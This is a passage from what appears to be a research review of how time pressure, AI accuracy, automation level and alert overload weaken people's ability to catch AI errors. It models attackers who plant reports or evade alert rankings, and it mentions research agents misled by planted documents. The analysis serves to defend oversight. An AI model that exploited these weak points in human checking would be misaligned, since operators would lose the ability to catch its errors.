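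When the system was wrong, people's accuracy dropped after they saw its verdict, by 44% with a 2-second limit, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10 seconds. The differences between time limits were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each limit, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. An earlier version of the experiment, which used easier faces, also showed the expected pattern, but it was not statistically significant either.

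People's confidence had a much clearer effect than time pressure on whether they switched to the system's answer. Those who said they were guessing switched in 30% of trials where the system was right and 33% where it was wrong. Those who said they were certain switched in 6.7% of trials in both cases. These percentages include trials where the person already agreed with the system, so they are not exact rates of switching when people disagreed, but they are no evidence that people could tell good advice from bad. Doing so would have been hard, because the photographs had disappeared by the time the advice arrived and people could check it only against their memory.

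### Advice before or after a first judgment

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest effect of hurry on overreliance. Participants played doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens by working through a list of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The study measured overreliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people followed. Some people saw the recommendation with the puzzle, and others had to give their own answer first.

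In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. Among those who saw the advice first, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked a timed shift kept up the faster pace after the timer was removed, so many of the untimed shifts were still hurried. For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues recruited 316 people and kept each of them either timed or untimed for the whole 20 minutes. With timers, overreliance rose from 41% to 59% among those who saw the advice first, but only from 36% to 44% among those who answered first.

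If following a bad recommendation counts as missing an error, the catch rate in the advice-first group fell from 59% to 41%. An attacker's expected gain, before costs, is proportional to the share of wrong answers that get through, so this drop would raise it by about 44%. But these were ordinary errors, and planted ones might be easier or harder to spot.

The timer recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle and did not cut anyone off. People in the advice-first group took 76 seconds on average without it and 41 seconds with it. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) saw the same thing with hotel reviews, where people with a 30-second limit used about 20 seconds. A deadline can therefore reduce checking even when it leaves time to check. The condition that a check must fit into the time left over, V ≤ T − A, describes how much an operator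 could check, and these people checked less.

The effect of hurry also depends on which part of the decision is rushed. Rastogi and colleagues showed people the AI's prediction at the start and found that, with more time, they moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues gave the advice after people had answered once and found that those with less time to reconsider usually followed it less. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, compare these results and suggest that hurried people stay close to whatever came first, whether it was the AI's answer or their own. That would explain why hurry did the most damage in the alien puzzles when the recommendation came first. It doesn't fully explain why overreliance also rose a little among people who answered before seeing the recommendation, but their timer covered both their first answer and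 their chance to revise it.

### Following a better judge

Hurried people may follow an AI because they can't find its errors, or because they know it is more likely to be right than they are. Experiments that measure only how often people agree with the AI can't distinguish these two reasons, and measuring accuracy is not much better.

Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100. A hurried operator accepts every answer and gets 90 right. An operator with more time corrects five of the ten errors but wrongly overrules four correct answers, and gets 91 right. Their accuracy is almost the same, but their catch rates, the share of the AI's errors they correct, are zero and 50%. Suppose somebody then tampers with ten of the AI's correct answers to make them wrong. If these are no harder to spot than the other errors, the first operator gets 80 right and the second about 86. An organisation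 that had compared the two only on ordinary cases would see little reason to give operators more time.

The alien puzzles show the same pattern in milder form. Under time pressure, overreliance in the advice-first group rose by 18 percentage points, but the group's accuracy score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. The score for people without AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. If the goal is to treat patients correctly, relying on the AI was the right choice.

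Older research on simpler aids gives stronger evidence that people defer more when hurried. In a simulated drone task in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looking for targets were more likely to depend on the aid when hurried. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* recounts a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller with a highly reliable aid. People with plenty of time tended to ignore the aid's recommendations and did worse than the aid alone, while hurried people tended to comply and matched or outperformed it. The follow-up found this advantage only for targets that were hard to find.

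Rieger and Manzey's luggage screeners got no such benefit, so people can't be counted on to defer to an aid under time pressure, even when deferring would help. The argument for deferring also assumes that the aid's past accuracy is a fair guide to the current case. A relief analyst may know that the AI has been right about 95 bridges out of 100, but someone who plants a report chooses which bridge the AI gets wrong.

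### When more is at stake

Higher pay reduced overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, so high stakes might offset the effect of a deadline. Two other experiments make this seem less likely.

Haduong and Smith asked 302 crowdworkers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people do barely better than chance when unaided. For each review, the workers gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, which was wrong half the time, and answered again. They earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. For some reviews they also lost 80 cents if they were wrong, and for others they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

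The threat of losing money did not make people more discerning. Under that threat, they held on to a correct first answer against wrong advice 6% less often without an explanation from the AI, and 8% less often with an explanation written by a chatbot. Time pressure had a larger effect on the averages. In the groups that saw explanations, people resisted wrong advice and accepted correct advice less often. Haduong and Smith attribute this to greater reliance on the AI, but greater reliance would have led people to accept more of its correct advice. The pattern looks more like worse judgment about when to follow the AI. In the statistical models, pressure reliably predicted lower accuracy but did not reliably predict either kind of reliance.

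In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 people diagnosed a bone disease in X-rays of imaginary creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The high-stakes group read that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, but only with higher accuracy. The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis when the AI was advising them, but followed it more often when it was wrong. When participants had been right and the AI was wrong, the median participant in the high-stakes group kept their diagnosis 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group, although this last difference narrowly missed significance.

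The bonus rules make this more surprising. Anyone who always copied the AI would have scored 70%, which was enough for part of the bonus in the low-stakes group but too little for any bonus in the high-stakes group. The high-stakes group therefore had more reason to disagree with the AI, yet they did so less often. But both groups gave the task the highest rating for importance, so the demanding accuracy target may have affected them more than the story about a deadly disease.

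Johnson suggests that people deferred to the AI under pressure because the diagnosis was too hard for them to confirm their own judgments. This would reconcile the result with the mazes, where anyone who traced a path could see whether it reached the exit. Higher stakes may make people try harder in both cases, but the extra effort reduces overreliance only if checking can show whether the AI is right. An analyst who is anxious about the convoy might read the AI's summary three times, more convinced each time, without opening any of the reports.

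### Clinicians with two minutes

Mastrianni and colleagues tested a task closer to multi-source synthesis. They recruited 35 clinicians who treat severe injuries, from six American health systems, and played them 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. In each case, a voice spent about a minute and a half reading out the ambulance crew's report and the examination findings, while a monitor showed the vital signs. The clinicians then had 30 more seconds to finish deciding whether the child needed a blood transfusion, neurosurgery or other urgent treatment.

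Participants had no AI support in some cases. In others, a simulated AI collected the findings on one display as they came in, and in the rest it also recommended for or against transfusion and neurosurgery at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the display and recommendations as with no support. The display alone did not clearly improve the odds.

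In the experiment, most clinicians ignored wrong advice when they were already short of time. In 31 decisions, a clinician had already chosen correctly when a wrong recommendation appeared, and clinicians switched to the wrong answer in only two of them. Correct advice did not move them much either. Of 66 wrong answers that a correct recommendation contradicted, clinicians corrected 15. In a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, they had moved on to the next patient before it appeared. Every clinician worked under the same time limit, so the experiment cannot show what effect hurry had.

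In 12 decisions, the clinician had not yet answered when a wrong recommendation arrived, and six of those decisions ended up wrong. The sample is tiny, and these may have been the hardest cases, but the contrast with two out of 31 fits the idea that a first judgment protects people from bad advice.

All the planted mistakes were in the recommendations. The AI's synthesis of the findings was accurate, so nobody had to notice that it had omitted a symptom or reported a false one. The clinicians worried less about the synthesis. One surgical resident expected it to be "pretty objective", though another pointed out that it could emphasise the wrong thing. In the relief analyst's case, the false report causes harm through the synthesis.

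### Why the results differ

The experiments that varied time pressure and counted responses to wrong advice differ in almost every respect:

| Experiment | Time allowed | AI accuracy | When people saw the advice | Effect of hurry on following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues, 28 experts | 10 seconds or no countdown | About half of predictions highly accurate | With the image, two weeks after a first estimate | Equally frequent, with larger errors |
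| Hua and colleagues, 129 novices | 2, 5 or 10 seconds to view | 92% | After a first answer | No significant change |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment, 316 crowdworkers | 60-second timer or none | 70% | With the puzzle | Rose from 41% to 59% |
| Same experiment | Same | 70% | After a first answer | Rose from 36% to 44% |
| Haduong and Smith, 302 crowdworkers | 30 seconds or no limit | 50% | After a first answer | More frequent in some groups, but not reliably |

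The order of advice and judgment is the only factor these experiments tested directly. In both the alien puzzles and the luggage task, time pressure did less harm when people formed a view before seeing the advice. The mechanisms may differ, since the screeners became less accurate overall while the puzzle-solvers followed more bad advice, but the similar results are encouraging.

The length of the task probably matters too. Someone who has ten seconds to judge an image takes in most of it at a glance, so there is little deliberate checking for a countdown to remove. An alien puzzle took over a minute of working through rules, and a hurried person can skip most of that work by accepting the AI's recommendation. If this is right, experiments with tasks that last a few seconds will understate the effect of hurry on work that involves reading.

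Expertise has the opposite effect. The pathologists and trauma clinicians could check the AI's answer against years of practice, while participants in the alien medicine task had no expertise to draw on. The AI's accuracy also complicates the comparison, because people have good reason to follow an aid that is right 92% of the time, and researchers have few errors to count. No experiment here varied all of these factors together, so we cannot tell how much of the disagreement each accounts for. Hurry seems to make people rely somewhat more on AI, but the evidence that it makes them miss more of the AI's errors is weaker and rests largely on one experiment with crowdworkers.

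Nearly all of these tasks involved one image, one puzzle or one short text. Even the trauma cases each concerned a single patient, and the clinicians heard everything the AI had received. No participant had to judge a summary of documents they had no time to open. The errors were either a model's natural mistakes or ones the researchers inserted to reach a set error rate, and no experiment included an adversary who chose the errors or tried to make them convincing.

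The time limits are also far shorter than the analyst's half hour. *Offloading Score* (2026) describes a rare longer experiment in which people built web applications with any AI tools they liked in either one hour or four, with 20 people in each group. But the experiment was designed to validate a new measure of reliance, and it assumed that people rely more on AI when hurried. A higher score in the one-hour group would therefore not be independent evidence that they do.

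The relief analyst's situation most resembles the condition in which hurry did the most harm. Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's answer would require reading a good part of the 40 reports, and the analyst is using the AI because there is no time for that. An analyst who knows the valley well might still write down a guess about the bridge before opening the summary, but a newcomer would have no basis for one.

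## Do people catch fewer errors as AI gets better?

Suppose the convoy can wait until tomorrow. The analyst now has time to read all 40 reports, but the AI has been right about every bridge for six months. Reading the reports would probably just confirm its answer, so the analyst works on something else. If people check less because the AI is usually right, checking can be weak even without a deadline, and it may get weaker as AI improves.

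The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a job because they expect a machine to do it more reliably than a person, but they leave the person to watch for trouble and take over when the machine can't cope. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both. People find it hard to keep paying attention to something that rarely goes wrong, and they lose skills they don't practise. They also tend to take over when conditions are unusual, which is when they need the most skill.

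Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person can't follow its decisions step by step as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The analyst reading a two-minute summary of 40 reports is in much the same position.

Recent writers apply the argument to modern AI. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, warn that people risk becoming passive supervisors when AI replaces their analysis instead of supporting it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* adds that a fluent recommendation, especially from a language model, makes people put less effort into working out an alternative. These are reasons to expect people to check less, but they don't show how much less.

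### The lumberjack effect

Researchers often divide a job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a machine might flag abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump. The degree of automation rises as the machine takes on later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

Wickens (2021) argues in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* that a higher degree of automation helps more when the machine is right and hurts more when it fails. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

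Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, treating conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly, −1 if they are exactly opposite and 0 if they show no consistent relationship.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
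|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures support the lumberjack effect, but τ measures how consistently performance fell, not how far, so an average of −0.34 could come from small or severe losses. All but four of the experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts.

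The loss seemed to grow when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that covered both, the average τ was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The second figure comes from only two of the six experiments, and Manzey was an author of both.

In a robot-arm experiment that Wickens describes, people steered a simulated arm unaided, with a line on the screen showing the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After several hours of practice and six flawless trials, the researchers disabled the collision warning and fed in wrong coordinates that led the arm into a table. People using the autopilot did best while it worked and worst when it failed. The line also improved on unaided steering, and it caused little extra harm when it was wrong. Wickens attributes this to people keeping better track of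 a situation when they choose the actions themselves.

Even so, the analyst might not be safe if the AI only reported on the bridges and a person chose the town. People steering the arm could see the table on camera even when the line was wrong, but the analyst can't see the bridge. Also, the nine experiments on breakdowns tested whether people could take over after the automation had stopped working, whereas an AI that is wrong about a bridge keeps running as usual. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a loss of awareness. With more automation, awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

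### A stuck valve in a nuclear control room

The shortage of experts led to a long dispute. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through procedures by hand or with a computer system at three degrees of automation. During a test of the pressure relief system, one valve stuck open and the procedure could not continue. The crews had to notice this and close another valve to block the leak. The same fault complicated the emergencies that followed.

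More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the fault or reduce their workload. Their awareness of the situation improved, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important is that the valve broke but the computer system that guided the crews kept working. They argue that a working system could well make it easier to deal with a broken valve, so the experiment could not show what happens when the system itself is wrong.

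Skraaning and Jamieson returned to this point in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which uses three aviation incidents to argue that researchers often define automation failure too narrowly. They have a good case for control-room design, because automation depends on valves and sensors, and a crew has to cope whichever part breaks. But the objection is decisive for the catch rate, because the crews received no wrong advice to catch.

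Another objection is about how the experiment measured awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated the importance of eight measurements, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that knowing a valve matters is different from knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the meta-analysis itself accepted many indirect measures of awareness. Both criticisms seem fair, so neither side's evidence on awareness is strong.

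Wickens and colleagues also noted that eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion after adding data from two more scenarios and again finding no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or performance (p = 0.70). They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at 94%, although power depends on the size of the effect being tested for. The larger analysis answers much of the objection, at least for large effects.

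The remaining two objections are harder to answer. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether gains in normal operation come with losses during a failure. The operators also reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight, and later suggested that operators might have disliked an unfamiliar system. That is possible, but the ratings were the experiment's most direct measure of the problem.

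Jamieson and Skraaning showed that more automation does not always make experts worse at handling a fault. Wickens and colleagues showed that the study did not test how experts respond to wrong advice. They also accept that it is still unclear how far the lumberjack effect, in which more automation makes people worse at handling its failures, applies to real work.

An air traffic experiment in Wickens's talk comes closer to such a test. Its 48 participants, who all had some experience of air traffic control, used an aid that gave perfect advice on avoiding collisions until it recommended a manoeuvre into the path of another aircraft. Success rates dropped sharply on this first failure, but much less among the half of the participants who had an extra display of the aircraft's altitudes, which let them see the new conflict. Experienced people can therefore make a mistake by following a good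 aid, although the experiment did not test whether an aid that did less would have caused less harm.

### Accuracy and complacency

Those experiments varied how much of the job the machine did. An AI can also improve by doing the same job more accurately, and researchers have separately studied how this affects checking. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as monitoring a system too little, which leads to failures, and cites several studies in which it was more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they worked by hand. So using a worse AI would not fully restore the attention people give to their own work.

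Researchers disagree about when complacency occurs. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found it when people had other tasks competing for their attention, which suggests that an analyst with one question and plenty of time should be fairly safe. But in *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was complicated to verify. Lyell and Coiera link the bias to mental effort, which fits the maze experiments, where people relied on the AI more when its explanations were harder to check. The evidence in their review is uneven because few of the studies tested the bias statistically against a group without the aid.

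*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* complicates the explanation. In its experiment, participants prescribed medicines with software that warned them about dangerous prescriptions. Correct warnings led to far fewer errors. When the software missed a dangerous prescription, participants often missed it too, and they sometimes acted on false warnings. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, harder tasks and interruptions made no difference to these errors. Later prescribing research measured checking directly. People opened the relevant drug references less often with faulty software than with none, and those who spent a smaller share of their time on the references made more errors.

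Complacency may also depend partly on people's experience of errors. *Check the box!* cites studies in which people who had encountered a system's errors during training checked its output more afterwards. An AI that is nearly always right may therefore give people few reminders to check. Its remaining errors may also be hard to anticipate. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a normally reliable medical AI can confidently give a wrong answer about a kind of case that is new to it, and that a busy clinician may not question it.

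Rarity alone may also make errors harder to spot. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in simulated luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They had no machine to rely on, so trust in automation can't explain the difference. People tend to stop looking sooner when they almost never find anything.

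Some of these misses may have been slips by people pressing "no" out of habit. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, and the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that it persisted in harder searches, even when people could correct their answers. Someone checking an AI's summary has time to reconsider, which should prevent slips, but still has to decide how long to keep looking for an error that probably isn't there.

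This also matters for the deadline experiments. In the hotel-review one, for example, the AI was wrong half the time, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Operators who see one error in 100 answers would probably catch a smaller share of the errors, with or without a deadline.

### Nurses with good and bad predictions

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) tested how much wrong advice from a medical AI can harm people's judgment. According to the researchers' article for a general audience, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They saw the cases with no AI help,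 with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency care, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes.

The researchers scored participants on how well their ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with having no AI, participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. On a scale like this, a 100% drop means people can no longer tell the two groups apart, and a larger drop means they worry more about non-emergency patients than about emergency patients.

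On their own, the nurses often easily handled the cases that misled the AI. This makes the result more worrying than a failure to spot a difficult error, because the prediction seems to have displaced knowledge they already had. Morey and colleagues suggest that the predictions changed how participants thought about the patients. They do not think that participants were lazy or had decided to leave the judgment to the AI. Adding notes to the predictions did not help much, and notes alone had a similar but weaker effect.

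The AI in this study only assessed the patient and did not recommend any treatment. Analysis of this kind is supposedly safer than action. For an analyst who relies on an AI's summary of 40 reports, this study is probably a better guide than the robot arm case.

These percentages describe the best and worst predictions, so they don't give the AI's overall effect. If every prediction either improved performance by 60% or reduced it by 108% (the midpoints of the two ranges), the AI would help on average as long as fewer than about 36% of its predictions were misleading. Many useful systems would be well below that threshold. The study also doesn't show whether people would have resisted the bad predictions better if the AI had been wrong more often.

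### Fewer errors, but more of them get through

An example with invented figures shows how an AI can become safer overall while its remaining errors become more likely to get through. Suppose two AIs each answer 1,000 questions like the analyst's, with no deadline. As before, checking an answer means reading the four reports behind it, which takes 24 minutes and reveals an error, if there is one, 80% of the time. The older AI is right 80% of the time, and operators check three-quarters of its answers. The newer AI is right 98% of the time, and operators check only a quarter of its answers.

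| Per 1,000 answers | Older AI | Newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI makes | 200 | 20 |
| Answers operators check | 750 | 250 |
| Errors they catch | 120 | 4 |
| Errors that get through | 80 | 16 |
| Share of errors that get through | 40% | 80% |

The newer AI is better for ordinary use. Even if operators stopped checking, only 20 errors would get through, compared with 80 before.

Checking less often may also be sensible. Operators find one error for every 2.5 hours of checking with the older AI, and one for every 25 hours with the newer one. A manager could reasonably decide that catching an ordinary mistake isn't worth 25 hours of an analyst's time, and it would be unfair to call that decision complacent.

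An attacker's payoff, however, depends on the share of errors that get through. In the earlier example, an attack has a 30% chance of changing the AI's answer and costs 5, and the attacker gains 100 if the operator acts on the changed answer. If operators catch planted errors as often as ordinary ones, 40% get through with the older AI and 80% with the newer one. The attacker's net payoff is then 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 7 with the older AI and 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 19 with the newer one. The chance of changing the newer AI's answer would have to fall to 15% to bring the payoff back down to 7.

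It might be, but we can't tell from its accuracy on honest material. The AI research agents that Zhu and colleagues tested adopted the false conclusions only when the researchers had planted documents supporting them.

Whether the newer AI is still safer overall depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Suppose attackers change four of the 1,000 answers with either AI, and acting on a changed answer does 40 times as much harm as an ordinary error because attackers choose which answers to change. The expected harm is then 80 + 0.4 × 4 × 40 = 144 with the older AI and 16 + 0.8 × 4 × 40 = 144 with the newer one, so four changed answers in 1,000 cancel the benefit of the newer AI's accuracy.

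This result depends on the assumption that operators cut their checking from three-quarters of answers to one-quarter, but no experiment here measured such a change for AI that summarises documents. If they kept checking three-quarters, only eight ordinary errors would get through and the attacker's payoff would stay at 7. But the extra checking would take 200 hours to catch eight more ordinary errors, which an organisation that had never noticed an attack would find hard to justify.

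## What happens to oversight when alerts and approval requests pile up?

An operator can run out of time even when no decision is urgent. Suppose the relief agency's AI now sends the analyst 60 assessments a day, on everything from bridges to fuel stocks. Reading the four reports behind each answer still takes 24 minutes, so the analyst can check 20 assessments in an eight-hour day. The other 40 wait until the next day, when 60 more arrive. Checking all 60 in a day would leave eight minutes for each, so the analyst must skip some, rush them all or fall further behind every day.

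If an operator has H minutes a day for N items, and a full check takes V minutes, the operator can check everything only when V ≤ H/N. Doubling the number of items therefore halves the time available for each. Uneven arrivals make this worse. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) attributes the most serious failures in network monitoring to sudden surges in alerts rather than to the usual rate. An analyst who can check 20 items a day and normally gets 15 has only 5 spare checks a day. If 100 items arrive in one day, 80 will be left over, and clearing them will take another 16 working days.

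Too many warnings, most of them false or unimportant, can also make operators pay less attention to warnings, which is called alert fatigue. A fatigued operator pays less attention even to the few items that someone merely short of time could still check carefully. Hospitals have the best data on this because their software logs each warning and how the clinician responded.

### Warnings in hospitals

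When a doctor prescribes a drug that may react badly with another, prescribing software shows an alert that the doctor can accept or override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46% to 96%. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a hospital in Leuven overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about interactions classed as very severe.

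Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested what predicts whether clinicians accept alerts. They used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Clinicians with more patients or appointments per year were no less likely to accept a reminder. But acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per appointment, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

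If extra reminders cause a drop of this size, adding more eventually reduces the total number that clinicians accept. A clinician who accepts 40% of reminders when each appointment brings one would accept about 0.59 reminders per appointment with three, but only 0.48 with five. The total accepted peaks at three reminders per appointment, and the study's median was 3.2. However, Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not change how many reminders anyone received, so differences between the clinicians' patients may explain some of the drop.

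The workload result leaves open whether time pressure does harm, because the records had no measure of it. A part-time clinician can have few appointments in a year and still be rushed on the days they work. In hospital interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians named time pressure as a cause of fatigue, along with irrelevant and badly timed alerts.

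Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders and found no general decline in acceptance as clinicians got used to them. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) seems to show the opposite for a new alert at a Singapore hospital, which asked physicians whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. Physicians dismissed 91% of 66,049 alerts, most of them in under three seconds, and specialists were about as quick as interns. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds on a physician's first alert to 2.4 seconds on the 60th.

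Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to habit. In their model, habit strength starts at 0, and each dismissal moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards 1. If the fraction is 0.1, ten dismissals in a row bring it to 0.65. Stronger habits were associated with more frequent and faster dismissals. But this measure is a running average of past choices, so it would also be high for a physician who had decided to keep the catheter and didn't want to give a reason each time. The short response times are also ambiguous. A physician doesn't need to read the same text a 60th time, but two seconds is enough to decide about the catheter only if the physician already knows the patient.

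The two studies measured different outcomes, and people can respond faster while their acceptance rate stays level. Their findings on repetition are more consistent. The catheter alert reappeared whenever a physician opened the patient's record, until somebody answered it, and it fired an average of 35 times per patient. In New York, after clinicians overrode a reminder, they overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient. Repetition therefore predicts overrides better than workload does, at least when researchers measure workload in patients and appointments per year.

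Overriding an alert is often the right decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may know of an exception. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 68% of 496 overrides appropriate, even though the sample came from the clinicians who overrode alerts most often. Many of the other overrides exposed patients to serious risks, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

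An alert's content can strongly affect whether clinicians accept it. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines a more selective alert, which warns about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts, and the rate was the same in 2024 as in 2020. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 96% when the patient had not. This difference looks more like judgment than fatigue, because it makes sense to consider a patient's experience with a drug. Emergency clinicians, who often work in a hurry, accepted 72 of their 75 alerts.

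Researchers can't tell whether fatigue is letting errors through unless they know which overrides were mistakes, and they seldom report this. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate, and only one said how it measured fatigue, which was by counting alerts. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses, after allowing for other causes. This measure is much closer to a catch rate than an override rate is.

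### When analysts read a tenth of the alerts

Security teams face larger numbers of alerts, but the evidence is weaker. CIO Dive reports a 2026 Ponemon Institute survey in which 649 IT and security practitioners said their organisations received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. Crogl, which sells AI for security operations, commissioned the survey, and TechSpective (2026) warns readers to bear that in mind.

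Other estimates of alert volume differ widely. Techzine reports a survey by another vendor, Vectra AI, that found nearly the same share of alerts left unaddressed (63%) but only 2,992 alerts a day. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 a day and the largest ones near 1,000. These sources must define alerts differently or describe very different organisations.

The term "investigated" is just as vague. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* describes a survey by a third vendor, Prophet Security, in which the average investigation took 75 minutes. At that rate, investigating 37% of 4,330 alerts would take about 2,000 hours a day, or 250 eight-hour shifts. Most of the alerts that Ponemon's respondents counted as investigated probably got a much quicker look. Two in five of Prophet's respondents had disabled or considered disabling a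 detection rule because they couldn't keep up with its alerts.

The Ponemon figures are still useful for a worked example. Analysts who investigate 37% of 4,330 alerts look at 1,602. If they choose them at random, and each real attack sets off one alert, an attack has a 37% chance of being among them. If an AI instead ranked the alerts and passed on only the top tenth, or 433, and these contained 95% of the real attacks, analysts would see 95% of the attacks instead of 37% and have 3.7 times as long for each alert.

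| Alerts that analysts investigate | Number per day | Chance of investigating an ordinary attack | Chance if the attacker can always avoid the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1,602 | 37% | 37% |
| Top tenth only | 433 | 95% | 0% |
| Top tenth and 1,169 of the rest at random | 1,602 | 96.5% | 30% |

The policies in the last two rows perform almost the same against ordinary attacks but very differently against an attacker who can influence the ranking. A team that tested its ranking only on past attacks would therefore see little reason to read anything outside the top tenth.

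An analyst can investigate an alert and still not recognise the attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* notes that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If ten of the 4,330 alerts were real attacks, the top tenth would contain 9.5 of them on average, or about one attack in every 46 alerts. Attacks would still be rare enough for analysts to miss some, as people searching simulated luggage miss tools that rarely appear.

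The 95% is an assumption, but simple methods can do about as well in tests. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen et al., 2026) ranked alerts using a few statistical signs of trouble, such as one machine setting off several kinds of alert within an hour. The method was tested on eight datasets, most from simulated networks. In the two datasets where attack alerts were rarest, the top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of 44 and 50 of 51 attack alerts, respectively. Ranking by each alert's stated severity would have put about 29 and 8 in the top tenth.

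In both datasets, however, the real alerts came from an attack with many steps, so a team that missed one alert had dozens of other chances to notice the intruder. An attack that sets off a single alert would be harder to rank highly, because clusters of alerts were the most useful signs in these tests.

The ranking also worked less well in real time. The best version waited about half an hour before ranking each alert, so that it could take account of alerts that arrived shortly afterwards. Uetz and colleagues measured quality by the chance that a randomly picked real alert ranks above a randomly picked false one. This was 0.92 with the delay and 0.75 without it, little better than the 0.72 for severity alone, so analysts who can't wait lose most of the benefit.

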